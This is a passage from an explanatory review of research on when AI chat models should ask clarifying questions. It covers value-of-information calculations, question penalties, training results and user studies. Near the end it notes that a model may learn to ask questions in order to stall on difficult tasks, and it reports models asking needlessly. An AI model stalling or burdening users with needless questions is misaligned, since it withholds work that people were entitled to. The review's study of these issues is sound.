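| Chooses whether to ask, trained on outcomes | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on outcomes beat training with a standard reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, even though that reward model was trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. In this test the reward model only had to choose between questions, so the result is good evidence that single-reply labels are a poor guide to which questions are useful, and less direct evidence that they favour answers over questions.

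Part of the gain from asking may also be artificial. On prompts with only one answer, where there was nothing to clarify, Llama 2's score still rose from 25.4 when it answered directly to 38.3 when it asked. Unlike most people looking up a fact, the simulated users already knew which answer they wanted, so their replies could contain hints. The researchers threw out replies that stated the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow the possibilities.

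### How often the model asked needlessly

When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask a clarifying question, it asked one on 56% of the prompts. Its choices matched people's judgments of which prompts were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely better than the 52.1% for asking at random on the same share of prompts. These figures imply that it asked on about 53% of the unambiguous prompts and 58% of the ambiguous ones.

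Zhang, Knox and Choi point out that a clarifying question doesn't always help the model answer a prompt that people find ambiguous. A separate model trained to detect ambiguity matched people's judgments more often (59.0%), but using it to decide when to ask led to slightly worse answers, with an F1 score of 23.9 against 24.3. Still, a question that improves the model's accuracy can burden a user who finds it needless.

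The scoring rule probably encouraged needless questions. It penalizes a question only when the question ties with the direct answer, so a question that helps one simulated user in a hundred still scores higher than the direct answer. The rule also counts every interpretation once, however rare it is. A developer who wants a model to ask sparingly needs to account for the probability of each context and the inconvenience of asking.

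### When a question is worth its cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, borrow a calculation from decision theory. A question is worth the improvement it brings to the final choice:

Value of asking = expected value of the best answer after the reply − value of the best answer now

The system should ask if this is more than the question costs the user in time and effort.

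In the drug-dose example, the best single answer is B, which is worth 0. If users reply truthfully, clinicians get A, worth 1 to them, and parents get B, worth 0:

Value of asking = (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) − 0 = 0.8

Asking is therefore worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.8, or four-fifths of what a clinician gains from the bare figure. A one-line question with two possible replies would probably be much less inconvenient than that.

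The value of asking depends on the share of parents, p, and a parent's loss from reading the bare figure, L. Giving everyone A is worth (1 − p) − pL, and giving everyone B is worth 0, so the value of asking is the smaller of 1 − p and pL.

| Share of parents | Parent's loss | Value of A for everyone | Best single answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | −4.0 | B | 0.50 |
| 20% | 9 | −1.0 | B | 0.80 |
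| 10% | 9 | 0 | Tie | 0.90 |
| 1% | 9 | +0.90 | A | 0.09 |
| 20% | 1 | +0.60 | A | 0.20 |
| 20% | 99 | −19.0 | B | 0.80 |

A clarifying question is most useful when users are split almost evenly between the two answers. If only 1% of users are parents, asking everyone whether they have children is hardly worth bothering the other 99%.

In the last row, raising the parent's loss from 9 to 99 doesn't make the question more valuable, because a careful system would already give everyone the plain explanation. Asking only improves the answer for clinicians. Higher stakes justify more questions only when they raise the value of choosing correctly. For instance, multiplying every value in the example by ten would also multiply the value of asking by ten.

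Dong and colleagues tested a version of this calculation in which a language model estimates the probabilities and generates possible replies. In one test, the system could earn 1 point for identifying an animal or 10 for diagnosing a patient, with the same penalty per question. It kept asking questions in the medical cases, where even a moderately informative one was worth the penalty. The method matched or beat the best of several carefully tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and penalty.

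The method did poorly when the penalty for asking was high. At the highest penalty tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged −0.96 points, while never asking would have scored 0. It also relies on the models' probability estimates, which were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals, though mistakes would matter more in diagnosis.

### When the user replies wrongly

The value of 0.8 assumes that everyone replies truthfully. But people misread questions and choose the wrong option, and a parent who wants a quick figure might claim to be a clinician. Suppose each user replies wrongly with probability e and the system believes them. Clinicians then get the figure less often, and some parents get it by mistake:

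Value of asking = 0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 9 × e = 0.8 − 2.6e

If 10% of replies are wrong, the question is still worth 0.54. At about 31% it is worth nothing, and above that the system would do better to ignore the reply and give everyone B.

Most of the damage comes from mistaking parents for clinicians, since each of those parents loses 9, while a clinician mistaken for a parent misses out on 1. If the parent's loss were 99, the question would become worthless at an error rate of about 4%. High stakes can therefore make a question much more sensitive to errors without making it more valuable. A short warning next to the bare figure would limit the harm from a wrong reply and barely inconvenience clinicians.

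### Answers that cover several cases

A system can also avoid asking by covering both cases in one reply, with the figure for clinicians first and then the explanation for parents. If everyone read the right part, this would be worth 0.8 minus the effort of reading a longer answer, and nobody would have to wait or reveal anything. But a parent might stop reading at the figure, which does the same harm as a wrong reply. Also, four yes-or-no facts about a user give 16 combinations, which is too many to cover in one answer.

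Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one model to choose between guessing, covering several interpretations and asking. It received the costs as part of its input and learned to maximise this reward:

Reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100, α is the penalty for a question and β is the penalty for each word. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 10 points and α is 2, it is worth asking. Covering a second interpretation might bring the same 10 points but take 20 more words. The longer answer is worth giving if β is 0.1 (a penalty of 2) but not if β is 0.7 (a penalty of 14). The penalties depend on the situation, since a long answer is tiresome on a small screen or when read aloud to a driver.

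Before this training, the researchers had the same model apply each strategy to every question. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, its accuracy was 52.3 when it guessed, 54.6 when it covered several interpretations and 62.7 when it asked. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, all three strategies scored between 14 and 17. The model was given the documents for the financial questions but had to rely on memory for the others, and finding out what the user meant was little help when it didn't know the answer.

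For training, Berant and colleagues simulated many conversations for each prompt and chose the strategy with the highest average reward across the possible interpretations. Otherwise the model could have learned from lucky guesses. The trained model asked for clarification on 43% of ambiguous financial questions and 21% of unambiguous ones. For general knowledge questions, the rates were 40% and 26%. These figures include conversations in which there was no penalty for asking a needless question.

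It also learned to respond to the penalty, asking on 55% of general-knowledge prompts when α was 0 and on 18% when α was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only told the penalties, asked more often instead, going from 24% to 50%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash went from 34% to 22%, so more recent models may need less special training for this.

In practice, the method treated every interpretation as equally likely, which would lower the value of asking from 0.8 to 0.5 in the drug-dose example. A developer with usage data could correct this.

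### Learning what to ask and when to stop

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also scores each reply by its effect on the whole conversation, which it estimates by simulating the next few turns. The score rises with success at the task and with an AI judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, training on this score raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

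Telling a model to ask questions worked less well. Wu and colleagues found that it improved results a little, but the model sometimes asked when it didn't need to. Training a model to imitate example conversations can make it worse. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports that a Qwen 2.5 model scored 0.50 on a writing task before training, 0.46 after imitating examples, and 0.65 after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for gathering information. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that models completed more tasks in shorter conversations after being rewarded for both the timing and the content of their questions.

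Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to stop asking questions too early. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out what an ambiguous phrase referred to, which sometimes took two or three questions. In one training run, after about 8,000 practice conversations, it stopped asking a second question. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed more. Its average reward was still 0.881, so a developer who looked only at the average could have missed the problem.

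Most of these methods depend on simulated users. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), for example, GPT-4o simulates the user from a statement of the user's true intent. Real users may not know what they want, and may not reply.

### How people respond to questions

In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied people with their own health questions. They first had 10 people try two chatbots, one that answered immediately and one that asked questions for several turns before answering. Eight preferred the one that asked questions. Some compared using it to talking to a doctor.

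In the next study, the chatbot put its questions inside long answers, and only 1 of 10 people replied to them directly. The others often hadn't noticed the questions or didn't think they mattered, and one thought they were rhetorical. So the researchers redesigned the screen to show the questions in the main column and the best answer so far beside them.

They compared this version with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash in a study of 130 people. In a direct comparison, people found the questioning chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference on efficiency, ease of use, or which chatbot they would choose for a future topic. The new layout may have contributed to the difference. The researchers also measured only people's opinions of the answers, not whether the answers were correct.

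A chatbot that asks clarifying questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three fixed requirements. Half answered two clarifying questions before receiving a plan, and the rest received one straight away. Everyone got one correct plan and two that each broke a requirement.

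| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People felt better understood when the assistant asked questions, and most didn't find them much effort to answer. People also requested fewer changes to suit their tastes, which suggests that the questions worked. But acceptance rates rose by about 15 percentage points for correct plans and 13 for faulty ones.

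Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty plan when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. For instance, someone who said they would install the lock themselves might get a suitable lock that arrived after their deadline. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of reading a plan that matched the reply, because the two always occurred together. The decisions were also hypothetical, so people may have checked the plans less carefully than they would have if spending their own money.

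A parent who has just told a chatbot about their child might similarly be less inclined to check the dose. The value-of-asking calculation leaves this out because it assumes the system gives the right answer once it knows the context. Developers could compensate by having the system check its answer more thoroughly on the topics it asked about, as Zheng and colleagues suggest.

### Asking the user and asking the labeller

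Context elicitation asks the labeller for missing information during training. The labeller can say whom they pictured sending the prompt, but doesn't know who will send it once the model is in use. Only the user knows that, so the model can ask them a clarifying question when it needs to find out.

A chatbot needs to learn both to ask a clarifying question and to use the reply. Asking "Are you a clinician or a parent?" is useless if the chatbot was never trained to answer the two differently. Zhang, Knox and Choi used separate models to ask the question and to answer after the reply. When they merged the models, the F1 score fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points, so asking and using the reply are to some extent different skills.

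A developer pays a labeller once for a context that can apply to many users, while every user who gets a clarifying question has to answer it. It therefore makes sense to ask labellers about anything that holds for a whole class of users, and to ask users only about what varies between conversations.

### Burden, privacy and stalling

Each question may take little effort to answer, but a user who gets one on every prompt will soon be annoyed. Penalizing the model for each question, as Berant and Dong do, deals with this only if the penalty is realistic. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, although a tenth question in a row is surely more irritating than the first. They accept that real effort is harder to model.

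Questions can also draw out things users would rather not disclose, such as a child's illness. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible and letting users decline. The calculation helps with the first, because a detail that wouldn't change the answer has no value. If the user declines, the system can give the best single answer, which here is the plain explanation.

A model may also learn to ask questions to put off difficult tasks, since a question can't be factually wrong. Scoring the final answer and penalising delay should discourage this. It would also help to give a provisional answer with the question, as the health chatbot did. In the drug-dose example, the system could give the plain explanation at once and add that it can supply the bare figure for a clinician. Parents would then have what they need, and only clinicians would have to reply.

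### Flips that a question can't settle

Underspecified prompts accounted for only about a fifth of the split comparisons that Zhang and colleagues read in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Many of the others came from differences in taste, and a question can help with some of these. A user can easily say whether they want a long answer or a short one, though a system that remembered the reply would serve them better. It's harder to ask someone what they find funny in a recipe written as nonsense verse, and showing them two short samples would probably work better than any question.

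When a model is deciding whether to refuse a request, the user may lie in answer to a clarifying question. Someone who asks how to open a locked door could explain that it's their own house, which would be a good reason to help. But a burglar would say the same thing, and the model can't check it. False answers may therefore be most common among the users for whom a mistake would matter most.

Clarifying questions can't resolve every disagreement between labellers. If two labellers disagree about whether an AI system should suggest ways to physically discipline a pet, asking the user won't settle it, because both could have guessed what the user wants. Someone other than the user has to decide whether the system should provide it. The user also can't help when labellers disagree because only one of them noticed a factual mistake. A parent who asks for a dose of medicine can give the child's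 age, but can't be expected to know which of two doses is right.
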